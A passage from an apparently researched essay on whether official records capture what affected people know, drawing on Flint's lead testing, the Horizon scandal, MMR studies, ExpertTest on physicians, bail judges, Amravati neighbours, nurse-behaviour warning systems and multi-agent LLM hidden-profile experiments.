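Flint's testing had several faults that made the lead figures too low. The instructions told residents to flush their taps the night before, which washes out some of the lead. At least half of the samples should have come from homes with lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the main. Pieper, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (2018), checked the addresses against a database of pipes. Only nine of the 96 homes they could locate from the 2014 survey had lead lines, and only seven of 69 in 2015. The 2015 result was originally 18, above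 the limit, until state officials had the city leave out two high readings. One was from Walters's house. Officials objected to her filter, although a filter is more likely to remove lead than to add it.

In August 2015 Walters and other residents handed out 300 sampling kits across the city, and people returned 277 of them to Virginia Tech. The researchers excluded homes on other water systems, which left 268 kits. Pieper and co-authors, including Walters, also recalculated the results for different mixtures of pipes.

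| Homes tested | 90th percentile for lead (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| City's official sample, 2014 | 6 |
| City's official sample, 2015 | 11 |
| Residents' survey, August 2015 | 26.8 |
| Residents' survey, adjusted so that half the homes have lead lines | 31.7 |
| Residents' survey, homes with copper lines only | 10.7 |

The copper-only figure nearly matches the city's official result for 2015, roughly as one would expect if the city had mostly tested homes without lead pipes.

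The state environment department still resisted. Its spokesman, Brad Wurfel, told a reporter that lead and copper were "home plumbing problems" (ACLU of Michigan, *Lead Astray*). Then Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, and her colleagues found that more of the city's children had high blood lead levels than before the switch. Flint went back to Detroit's water in October 2015. An independent task force mainly blamed state agencies and state-appointed emergency managers (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, *Final Report*, 2016). Workers removed the last known active lead service line on 31 July 2026, after replacing about 11,600 pipes (State of Michigan, *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon mark milestone, completed lead service line replacement in Flint*, 2026).

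An AI critic reading the official file in the spring of 2015 would have found the 2014 survey, with a lead result well below the limit, and an explanation for the high lead at one house. It would also have found a state official's false assurance to the EPA, given in February, that Flint had a corrosion control programme. The critic would very likely have told residents that their water met the lead standard, though this too is a judgement. A more suspicious critic could have requested the sampling instructions and the list of addresses, and asked why water that was officially fit to drink was ruining engine parts. Del Toral's argument that the whole city was at risk rested mostly on evidence of this sort. But he could dismiss the state's explanation for the lead at Walters's house because people had gone there and seen the pipes.

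The brown colour residents saw came largely from iron. They had not observed the lead, which has no colour or smell in water. But their complaints showed that something had changed, which was a good reason to test for substances they couldn't see.

### The Horizon shortfalls

Most British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often also keep a shop. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. At many branches, Horizon began to show cash missing from the till. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters liable for the missing money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

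Faults in the software had created many of these shortfalls. In one case that became known in 2015, the screen froze while a sub-postmistress was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Horizon counted the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000.

The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in a conviction. Both articles draw on the first volume of the public inquiry's report, and by either count, at least 940 people were convicted.

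The law made it hard for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Since 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had needed to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and from 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could swear that they had taken nothing, but Fujitsu held most of the evidence about the computer, including error logs that they had no way to search.

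Even a fairly reliable system can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, 20 sub-postmasters steal in a given year, and software faults create a shortfall at 50 other branches. The accounts are right at 99.5% of branches, so an expert witness could honestly call the system reliable. Yet 50 of the 70 people with a shortfall are innocent. An AI critic could make this argument from general knowledge, and it would have been very useful in court. But the critic could not identify which 50 were innocent, whereas each of the 70 knows whether they took the money.

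Sub-postmasters' accounts did not show that they disputed a shortfall, because Horizon had no button for doing so. At the end of each accounting period, they had to make good the difference or declare that the cash was there when it wasn't, which was a crime. Otherwise they could not open normally the next day. Many did one or the other, and their signed accounts then appeared to confirm the software's figures.

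In August 2008 Michael Rudkin, a sub-postmaster and union official, visited Fujitsu's offices and, by his account, watched an employee change branch accounts from there. Auditors arrived at his own branch the next day and reported a shortfall of £44,000. The Post Office at first denied the visit had happened, and it continued for years to claim falsely that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

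An AI critic given a single prosecution file from those years would probably have sided with the Post Office. Asking one of today's models would prove little, because they have read about the scandal. The file would have contained precise figures, signed accounts and a statement from Fujitsu, set against a denial that a guilty person would also have made. With all the files, a capable critic might well have noticed how many people with clean records had apparently started stealing after the software arrived. With Fujitsu's internal records, it could have gone further, because an engineer there wrote in 2006 that one fault had been causing trouble at branches for years.

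Sub-postmasters did not have the files, and many say the helpline told them that nobody else was having problems. Each had a private observation that meant little alone. In 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing its figures, brought others together in a campaign group. A group of 555 took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the convictions.

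The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The Post Office Project, a group of legal researchers, quotes his finding that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, responded that it "did not listen to postmasters". Five more volumes will cover how it happened. On 8 July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still some months from completion and that he would publish them together.

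### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes two ways people are wronged as sources of knowledge. One is testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener believes a speaker less than the evidence deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. One of Fricker's examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where racial prejudice keeps a white jury in 1930s Alabama from believing a Black defendant.

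When officials disbelieve a statement, they may leave it out of the record or record it as something else. Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress, blamed the Horizon software at her trial in 2010 and went to prison. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer hoped that her conviction would stop others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Each new complaint about the software should have made a fault seem more likely, but staff who regard complainants as thieves copying one another's excuse will find a hundred complaints no more persuasive than one.

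Fricker's definition fits the scandal only partly. Post Office investigators used a form that sorted suspects into crude racial categories, and some sub-postmasters of South Asian descent say that racism affected how the company treated them. But the company also disbelieved white sub-postmasters, and much of its disbelief came from its confidence in the software and its interest in defending it. The effect on the official record is the same whether the listener is prejudiced against the speaker or trusts the computer too much.

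People who expect not to be believed also stop talking. Many Cumbrian farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, not Chernobyl. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," one told Wynne's team. The farmers would not admit these doubts in media interviews, partly because some of their relatives and neighbours worked at Sellafield. A text-only critic searching 1986 newspapers for local dissent would have found much less than there was.

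Fricker calls the second kind hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when people cannot understand an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no shared concept for it, and it has none because people like them have had little say in forming its concepts. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A senior scientist there kept groping her and pressing himself against her. She became ill from the stress, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she did not get one. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She didn't know what to call it. The form listed "personal reasons", and the state refused her claim.

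In 1975 Wood and a group of other women compared their experiences, found that nearly all had a similar story, and agreed to call the problem "sexual harassment". Before then, a critic could have searched every personnel file at Cornell for the problem and found only a number of women recorded as having resigned for personal reasons.

Someone who describes what happened in ordinary words can learn from a language model that the experience has a name, that other people have had it and that there may be a law against it. Given thousands of free-text accounts, a model might also detect a common pattern before anybody has named it. It cannot do that with a form that offers only six boxes to tick, or one on which the applicant has reduced months of harassment to two words. It is unclear whether people would tell an AI interviewer more than they told the official.

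### When parents were wrong about the cause

The people affected were right in the Cumbria, Flint and Horizon cases, but the history of vaccines and autism shows that a critic shouldn't always side with those affected.

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with developmental and bowel problems. The parents of eight linked the start of their child's symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Later investigations found that Wakefield had misrepresented the cases, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Many other parents, who had nothing to do with Wakefield, also reported in good faith that their child had been speaking a few words, had the injection and then stopped speaking.

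Some autistic children lose words or social skills they once had, usually in their second year. Children often receive their first MMR dose shortly before or during that year, so coincidence alone will produce many cases in which the loss soon follows the injection. Suppose that 600,000 children have the vaccine, that 1% of them are autistic, and that a quarter of those lose skills at some point in the following 12 months for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. Then 1,500 children lose skills, and for about 58 of them the loss begins within two weeks of the injection. All 58 families would be describing a real sequence of events, but they couldn't tell from it whether the vaccine was responsible.

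To find out whether the vaccine raises the risk of autism, researchers have to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. Anders Hviid and colleagues did this in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), using Denmark's national health registers. They followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, including 31,619 who had not had the vaccine. Across the whole group, 6,517 children were diagnosed with autism. After adjustment for other differences, the rate among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The data are therefore compatible with no effect and hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%.

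A parent might reply that a national average could hide a small group of vulnerable children. Hviid and colleagues looked for such groups and found no increase in autism among children with an autistic sibling, among those with other risk factors for autism, or during particular periods after vaccination. No study can rule out an effect in a handful of children, but the parents' accounts can't establish one either, because parents would give the same accounts if the vaccine were harmless.

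### What happened and why

People who were present can usually say reliably what happened. They are much less reliable about why, since the cause may be in soil, a pipe or software that they can't inspect. Walters could say that her plumbing was plastic and that her child had a rash, but it took laboratory tests to find the lead. Sub-postmasters knew that they had stolen nothing, but some wrongly suspected their own staff.

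The Cumbrian farmers' theory about Sellafield was also a claim about a cause, and the evidence on it was mixed. Government scientists rejected it because, they said, the ratio of long-lived to short-lived caesium in the samples matched Chernobyl. That ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Wynne reports that the scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium matched Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including old weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were right that some of the caesium was there before Chernobyl, but they had not shown that Sellafield was the main reason for the lasting restrictions, which peat explains well.

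In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans re-examine the farmers' case and argue for separating expertise from the political right to take part in a decision. They think the farmers deserved a hearing about sheep because experience had made them experts on sheep, but not on isotopes. The limits of such expertise are not always so clear. A farmer who says that a fenced sheep will lose condition is making a causal claim, and it deserves weight because he has seen many sheep in varied circumstances. A causal claim by the parent of one autistic child deserves less weight because the parent has seen only one sequence of events.

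People's accounts of what happened to them or their families can also be wrong, because a theory about the cause can alter what they remember. In *Recall bias, MMR, and autism*, Nick Andrews and colleagues (2002) compared British parents whose children had lost skills. Parents whose children received an autism diagnosis after the publicity about MMR were more likely than those with earlier diagnoses to say the loss began shortly after vaccination. A note or video from the time is therefore better evidence than a later recollection.

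An AI critic that always preferred official data to personal accounts would be right about MMR and wrong about Flint. It could do better by asking how the data were collected. Danish doctors and clinics recorded vaccinations and diagnoses for nearly every child in the country before anyone knew what Hviid's team would compare. Flint's officials tested a few dozen homes, mostly of the wrong kind, and removed the reading that alarmed them. A critic can often find such differences by reading, if it asks for the sampling plan as well as the result.

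The same test can later contradict a community that was right before. By August 2017, Pieper and colleagues' survey of Flint put the 90th percentile for lead at 7.9, in line with the official figures. State and federal officials had criticised the researchers for their first results, and now activists attacked them for reporting that the water had improved.

One mistaken theory about a vaccine also doesn't discredit the next report. In 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that some children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep, after receiving the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. Hanna Nohynek and colleagues (2012) found that vaccinated young people in Finland had developed narcolepsy at almost 13 times the rate of unvaccinated ones. The families of the affected children, like the parents who blamed MMR for autism, had reported that a healthy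 child changed soon after an injection. Anyone who dismissed these families because studies had found no link between MMR and autism would have missed a real harm.

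## How much do people on the spot add to what the data already show?

Flint and the Horizon scandal are famous partly because the people on the spot turned out to be right. Famous cases can't show how much such people usually add to the data, since a worried employee who turns out to be wrong rarely makes the news. To measure that, researchers need many ordinary decisions, with known outcomes, by people who could see more than the data contain. They have found these in emergency departments, bail courts, an Indian city and hospital wards. Most of these studies compare people with a short list of recorded facts, which is much less than a current AI system could read.

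### Why accuracy is the wrong test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that an expert can be right less often than an algorithm and still know something that no algorithm with the same data could work out. Simple statistical models usually beat experts when both predict the same outcomes, but this doesn't show that the experts have nothing to add.

In their example, an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus some random noise. The algorithm is given only X. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. In a simplified version without the noise, X is always 4 or −4 and U is always 1 or −1. The algorithm's best prediction is X itself. The expert adds 1 for each positive quantity and subtracts 1 for each negative one. The last column shows a second expert, who uses the same crude method but sees only X.

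| X | U | Outcome | Algorithm | Expert who sees X and U | Expert who sees only X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| −4 | −1 | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

The algorithm is off by 1 every time and the expert who sees U is off by 3 every time, so anyone who had to choose between them would choose the algorithm. But someone with both predictions could get every outcome exactly right, because when the algorithm predicts 4, a prediction of 2 from the expert means the outcome is 5, and a prediction of 0 means it is 3. The expert who sees only X is also off by 3 on average but adds nothing to the algorithm, so no one could tell from average error which expert is worth listening to.

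Like the expert who sees U, the night-shift worker in the warehouse may be worse than an AI critic at ranking buildings by fire risk but still worth asking.

### Swapping decisions between identical patients

Because U is unrecorded, Alur and colleagues test indirectly whether an expert used it, with a procedure they call ExpertTest. Suppose two patients look identical in the data, and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor knew only what is in the data, the choice between them was arbitrary, and swapping the decisions would be as likely to help as to harm. If such swaps nearly always make matters worse, the doctor was using information missing from the data to tell the patients apart.

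Formally, the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that the expert's prediction, Ŷ, gives no information about the outcome, Y, to someone who already knows X. The test first pairs the cases whose recorded features are most alike. For each pair, it makes the equivalent of a coin toss to decide whether to swap the two predictions, and it then counts the errors in the whole shuffled data set. It repeats the shuffle many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled data sets that contain fewer errors than the real one, so a very small value means that the experts are unlikely to have done so well by luck. Researchers can run the test without knowing what U is or how the expert thinks.

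Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowels between 2014 and 2018. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system based on nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to the hospital within 30 days.

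| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians' accuracy was 55%, against 79% for a threshold of 7, but accuracy counts an unnecessary night in hospital as just as bad as sending home someone who is dangerously ill. About 420 in every 1,000 of these patients had a bad outcome. The physicians sent home about four of the 420. Using a threshold of 7 would have meant sending home about 113 of them, but would have spared about 350 other patients an unnecessary admission. A threshold of 1, which follows medical guidelines, is a fairer comparison because it is almost as cautious as the physicians' decisions. It is also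 slightly more accurate, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy might still conclude that its physicians added nothing to the score.

ExpertTest contradicts that conclusion. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions left the number of errors unchanged, as it must whenever the physicians had admitted both patients. The swap made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the swap would have been equally likely to help or hurt in each of those 44 pairs, and the chance of it helping in two or fewer would have been less than one in ten billion. (The paper gives p below 0.001 because it used 1,000 shuffles, which can't produce a smaller value.) No algorithm that has only these nine facts could fully reproduce what the physicians knew.

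The physicians certainly had extra information, but it only slightly increased the number of correct decisions. Random swapping would on average make 20 more pairs worse than it made better, adding 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. This probably understates what the physicians knew, because a yes-or-no decision hides much of it. If a physician admits both patients but is far more worried about one of them, the count does not reflect that greater worry.

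The study doesn't identify the extra information. It may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. An AI that read the patient's full notes would often find them in the list of medicines. But if the patient has rarely seen a doctor, the notes may not mention them, and the physician finds out by asking. So the result of 42 to two measures what physicians add to a nine-item form. An AI with the full notes might well close part of that gap, but the study can't show how much would remain.

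Part of the result may also have nothing to do with what physicians noticed. Urgent treatment counted as a bad outcome, and only patients in hospital could receive it, so admitting someone could have helped make the prediction come true. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited because a specialist decides on the treatment and because they counted readmissions, but they acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that influence outcomes. Also, if one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more of them, swapping decisions between hospitals would add errors even if no physician had noticed anything about any individual patient.

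### When judges overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who could see an algorithm's advice and chose to overrule it. The judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at liberty. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, judges must consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, and the judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of the cases.

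A judge who releases few defendants will see little misconduct even if they are bad at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, they could use the records of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

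On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably, so a court could not simply give only them the power to override.

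Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how judges used "private information", meaning anything the algorithm leaves out. Little of it was private observation, since the judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. At the hearing, the defendant appeared by video for less than five minutes and the judge typically asked no questions. The extra information was mostly in the same document as the risk score, where a language model could also read it: a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and sometimes an officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a witness.

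The study is therefore mostly about how well judges read a report. The better and worse judges treated the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the others to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the risk factors officers had noted. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The researchers call this evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive.

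Until the pandemic, the city interviewed defendants in person as part of the risk assessment. The interviewers had a better chance than the judge of noticing something new.

### What neighbours know about each other

Entrepreneurs in Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India, had much closer contact with the people they were judging. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested whether neighbours could predict whose business would grow most with a little extra money. Most of the businesses were tiny, such as tailors' shops or groceries, and lenders had hardly any reliable information about them.

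The researchers put the owners from 1,345 households into groups of about five neighbors. In a 2020 draft, Hussam and colleagues report that group members visited one another often, and that 87% of them knew exactly which of the others owned a motorcycle. Each person ranked the group by how much a $100 grant would raise each member's profits. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the participants to compare people of the same rank with and without the money.

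On average, a grant raised monthly earnings by 9.4% of its value, but by between 24% and 30% for people whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the main findings. They found a minor coding error that did not change the conclusions.

To check whether neighbours were relying only on facts that any questionnaire would show, such as age or education, Hussam and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's gain from recorded traits. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, the people in the top third by recorded traits alone earned 13.6% a month on the grant. When the ranking also used what neighbours had said, the top third earned 38%. The neighbours' reports added far more than the physicians'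 two percentage points, but the two figures measure different things, and the model in Amravati had no sales records or bank statements to learn from.

The researchers told half the groups of neighbours that their rankings were only for research, and told the other half that a high ranking would improve a person's chance of getting a grant. When a grant was at stake, accuracy fell by 30% to 34% because people pushed their relatives and close friends up the list, though they presumably knew just as much as people in the other groups.

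Small payments for honesty largely repaired the damage. The researchers couldn't pay people for being right, since no one can observe what a particular tailor would have earned without the grant. Instead, they used a scoring rule that compares each person's answers with those neighbours give at the same time and pays the most, on average, to people who report what they believe. An honest person could expect about $1.70 extra, two-thirds of a day's earnings. When grants were at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of people's reports about each other but did little for their reports about themselves. Letting neighbours see each other's answers helped only when no grants were at stake.

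A scoring rule of this kind needs several people who know about the same thing. It would work poorly for a night-shift worker who was the only person to see the alarm panel, because no one else could give a well-informed answer to compare with the worker's.

### How nurses' worry shows up in the data

Unlike the neighbours, who told researchers what they knew, nurses often pass on their worries without meaning to, through the way they keep records. A nurse may notice that a patient looks pale or slightly confused hours before the pulse or blood pressure changes. The nurse might add a comment to the patient's electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. A worried nurse also checks on the patient more often, and each check leaves a time-stamped entry. The paper sets out a method for using such behaviour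 in predictions.

A team led by Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University built CONCERN, a warning system that learns from this behaviour. It uses how often and when nurses assess patients to give every patient a new risk score each hour. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) says that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

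The team tested CONCERN for a year in 74 units of two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, choosing at random which units would use it. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, or about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The team estimated a 35.6% lower risk of death, a slightly smaller reduction than the raw percentages imply. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The rise in transfers makes sense if staff were acting on the warnings.

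The trial measured the effect of a whole package, including a new display and staff training, so it doesn't show how much information the nurses' behaviour contained. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) examined that information separately in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. They used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients at American hospitals and tried to predict, 12 hours ahead, who would die or have a cardiac arrest. Patients who died or had a cardiac arrest had an average of 37.5 heart-rate entries in their records, compared with 24.7 for everyone else.

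| What the prediction used | Share of flagged patients who deteriorated | Share of deteriorating patients it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A standard score based on vital signs | 12% | 24% |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 19% | 23% |
| Both | 26% | 28% |

So the number of times a nurse measured a patient's pulse was at least as useful as the pulse itself, and combining the two was better than using either alone. Some of the improvement may come from the method, because Wan and colleagues fitted the combined model to the data but used the vital-signs score with a fixed threshold. Nurses can also make frequent entries for reasons other than intuition, such as a doctor's order to monitor the patient closely. Still, *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, a July 2026 study, found a similar pattern in the messages that hospital staff send each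 other. The messages alone predicted deterioration only modestly well, but combining them with a standard risk score predicted it better than the score alone.

CONCERN detects nurses' private observations through the traces they leave in the data, such as extra checks. It has no camera at the bedside and cannot detect that a patient looked pale. It infers that somebody is worried, and a person then has to go to the patient to find out why. As Rossetti says, it "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" that nurses put into the data. If a hospital introduced automatic hourly readings for every patient, or had too few nurses for extra checks, much of the trace would disappear even if the nurses noticed as much as before.

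The trace is reliable partly because nurses, unlike an operator who has bypassed a safety valve, have no reason to hide it.

### When local information is large, small or noise

Neighbours don't always add as much as they did in Amravati. The 2020 draft by Hussam and colleagues cites a South African study in which borrowers were no better than the lender at identifying good borrowers among their peers. South Africa has a well-functioning credit bureau, and the lender had its own criteria for all applicants, so the lender already had much of the information the peers could have provided. The value of local information depends on how much is already in the record, so it can fall as the record improves, even if people on the spot know as much as before.

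How much people on the spot add also depends on the question. The same draft describes a study in Indonesia that asked villagers to identify their poorest neighbours. The villagers were worse than a formula based on household characteristics at finding the people who consumed least, but better at matching people's own sense of how poor they were. An AI critic that had only the consumption figures could have concluded that the villagers were simply making mistakes.

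People's judgements are most likely to be noise when they have had little contact with what they are judging. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* examined a business plan competition in Nigeria and found that the judges' scores did not correlate with the businesses' survival, sales or profits three years later. Reading a business plan is a much weaker basis for a prediction than living next door to its author. But machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models either, and every method predicted poorly. In Egypt, by contrast, a model trained on psychometric data about entrepreneurs could predict who would profit from a larger loan. Innovation Growth Lab's *Identifying and lending to high-potential entrepreneurs* says that lenders' existing practice had led to substantial misallocation. Better data may therefore help more than the opinion of another person who hasn't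 seen anything relevant.

All these studies average over many cases, which can hide the facts that matter most in dissent. Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouses and the alarm is secretly off in two of them. A critic that assumes every alarm works is right 99.8% of the time. Staff who report the two faults raise accuracy to 100%. Hardly anyone would notice that improvement in a table of results, even though those two warehouses may be where people would die.

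For more common problems, such as blocked fire exits, the company could use ExpertTest to find out whether its staff add anything to an AI critic. No two warehouses have identical paperwork, but Alur and colleagues point out that cases can be matched on an algorithm's own prediction. The company could therefore pair warehouses that the critic rated equally risky, swap the staff's opinions within each pair, and check whether the swapped opinions match the results of surprise inspections less well. If so, the staff know something that the critic's rating leaves out. They may have seen a blocked exit that isn't in any document, or the critic may have misread the documents. To help tell which, the company could repeat the test with a more capable model and the same paperwork. Any part of the staff's advantage that disappears was due to the first model's poor reading. If some advantage remains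 however good the model gets, the staff probably know something that isn't in the paperwork.

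## Do AI devil's advocates and AI teams bring unshared facts into the open?

A company might know that its warehouse staff have information missing from its paperwork and still never hear it, because people in meetings tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists have studied this tendency for four decades using hidden profiles, group tasks in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Researchers now give the same tasks to teams of AI agents and to groups of people joined by an AI.

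### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first of these experiments in 1985. Groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. The full set of facts favoured one candidate. The researchers told every student that candidate's weaknesses but divided most of the strengths among the group, so each student knew only a few. Most groups talked about the facts they had in common and picked a different candidate.

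Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7⁴ chance, or about 76%, because it stays out of the discussion only if all four leave it out. With seven people, the chance rises to about 92% for a fact everyone knows and stays at 30% for a fact only one person knows.

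Members also tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer, as Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) note in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. Some leave the talking to others, and some are nervous about disagreeing. Even after someone mentions a private fact, it is at a disadvantage because information persuades people more when another member confirms it, according to earlier research cited by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. If the night-shift worker tells a meeting that the alarm is off, nobody else there can confirm it.

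### Four village leaders and a flood

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks. In one task, four village leaders must decide whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill after heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies. A tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, which has a school that is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails, so North Hill now looks like the worst choice.

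Each leader also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Those facts rule out East Town. North Hill is the right answer because people can still drive there.

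None of the four private facts changes the answer on its own, so the leader who knows about the truck has little reason to think that fact matters. In this respect the task is harder than the warehouse meeting, where anyone who knows that the fire alarm is off can see why the others should hear it.

Li and colleagues first tried this task and two similar ones on groups of four people recruited online, who chatted for up to 15 minutes, and on groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then ran all 65 tasks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The agents did not know that their information differed. The table gives the average share of group members who chose the right answer.

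| Who took part | Facts split up, before discussion | Facts split up, after discussion | All the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the GPT-4.1 agents. The people were worse than the agents at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but better at getting the facts from each other.

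GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when they had all the facts and usually failed when the facts were split among them. They applied this filter before any discussion, so it did not guarantee that agents would still fail after discussion.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67% accuracy after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well a group of its agents would do.

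### Sharing the facts or reasoning from them

The agents might have failed because they did not share their facts, or because they could not combine the facts they heard. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks. In one version, every agent had to reveal everything it knew in the first round. In another, an extra agent, the secretary, summarised after each round what the others had disclosed.

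| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| With a secretary | 24% | 71% |
| Structured exchange | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent reveals everything first | 93% | 98% |

Once all the facts had been shared, the agents nearly always found the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents reason well enough but don't consider what others might know but haven't yet said. Weaker groups agreed on East Town before the hidden facts came out. Agents running the best models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more information.

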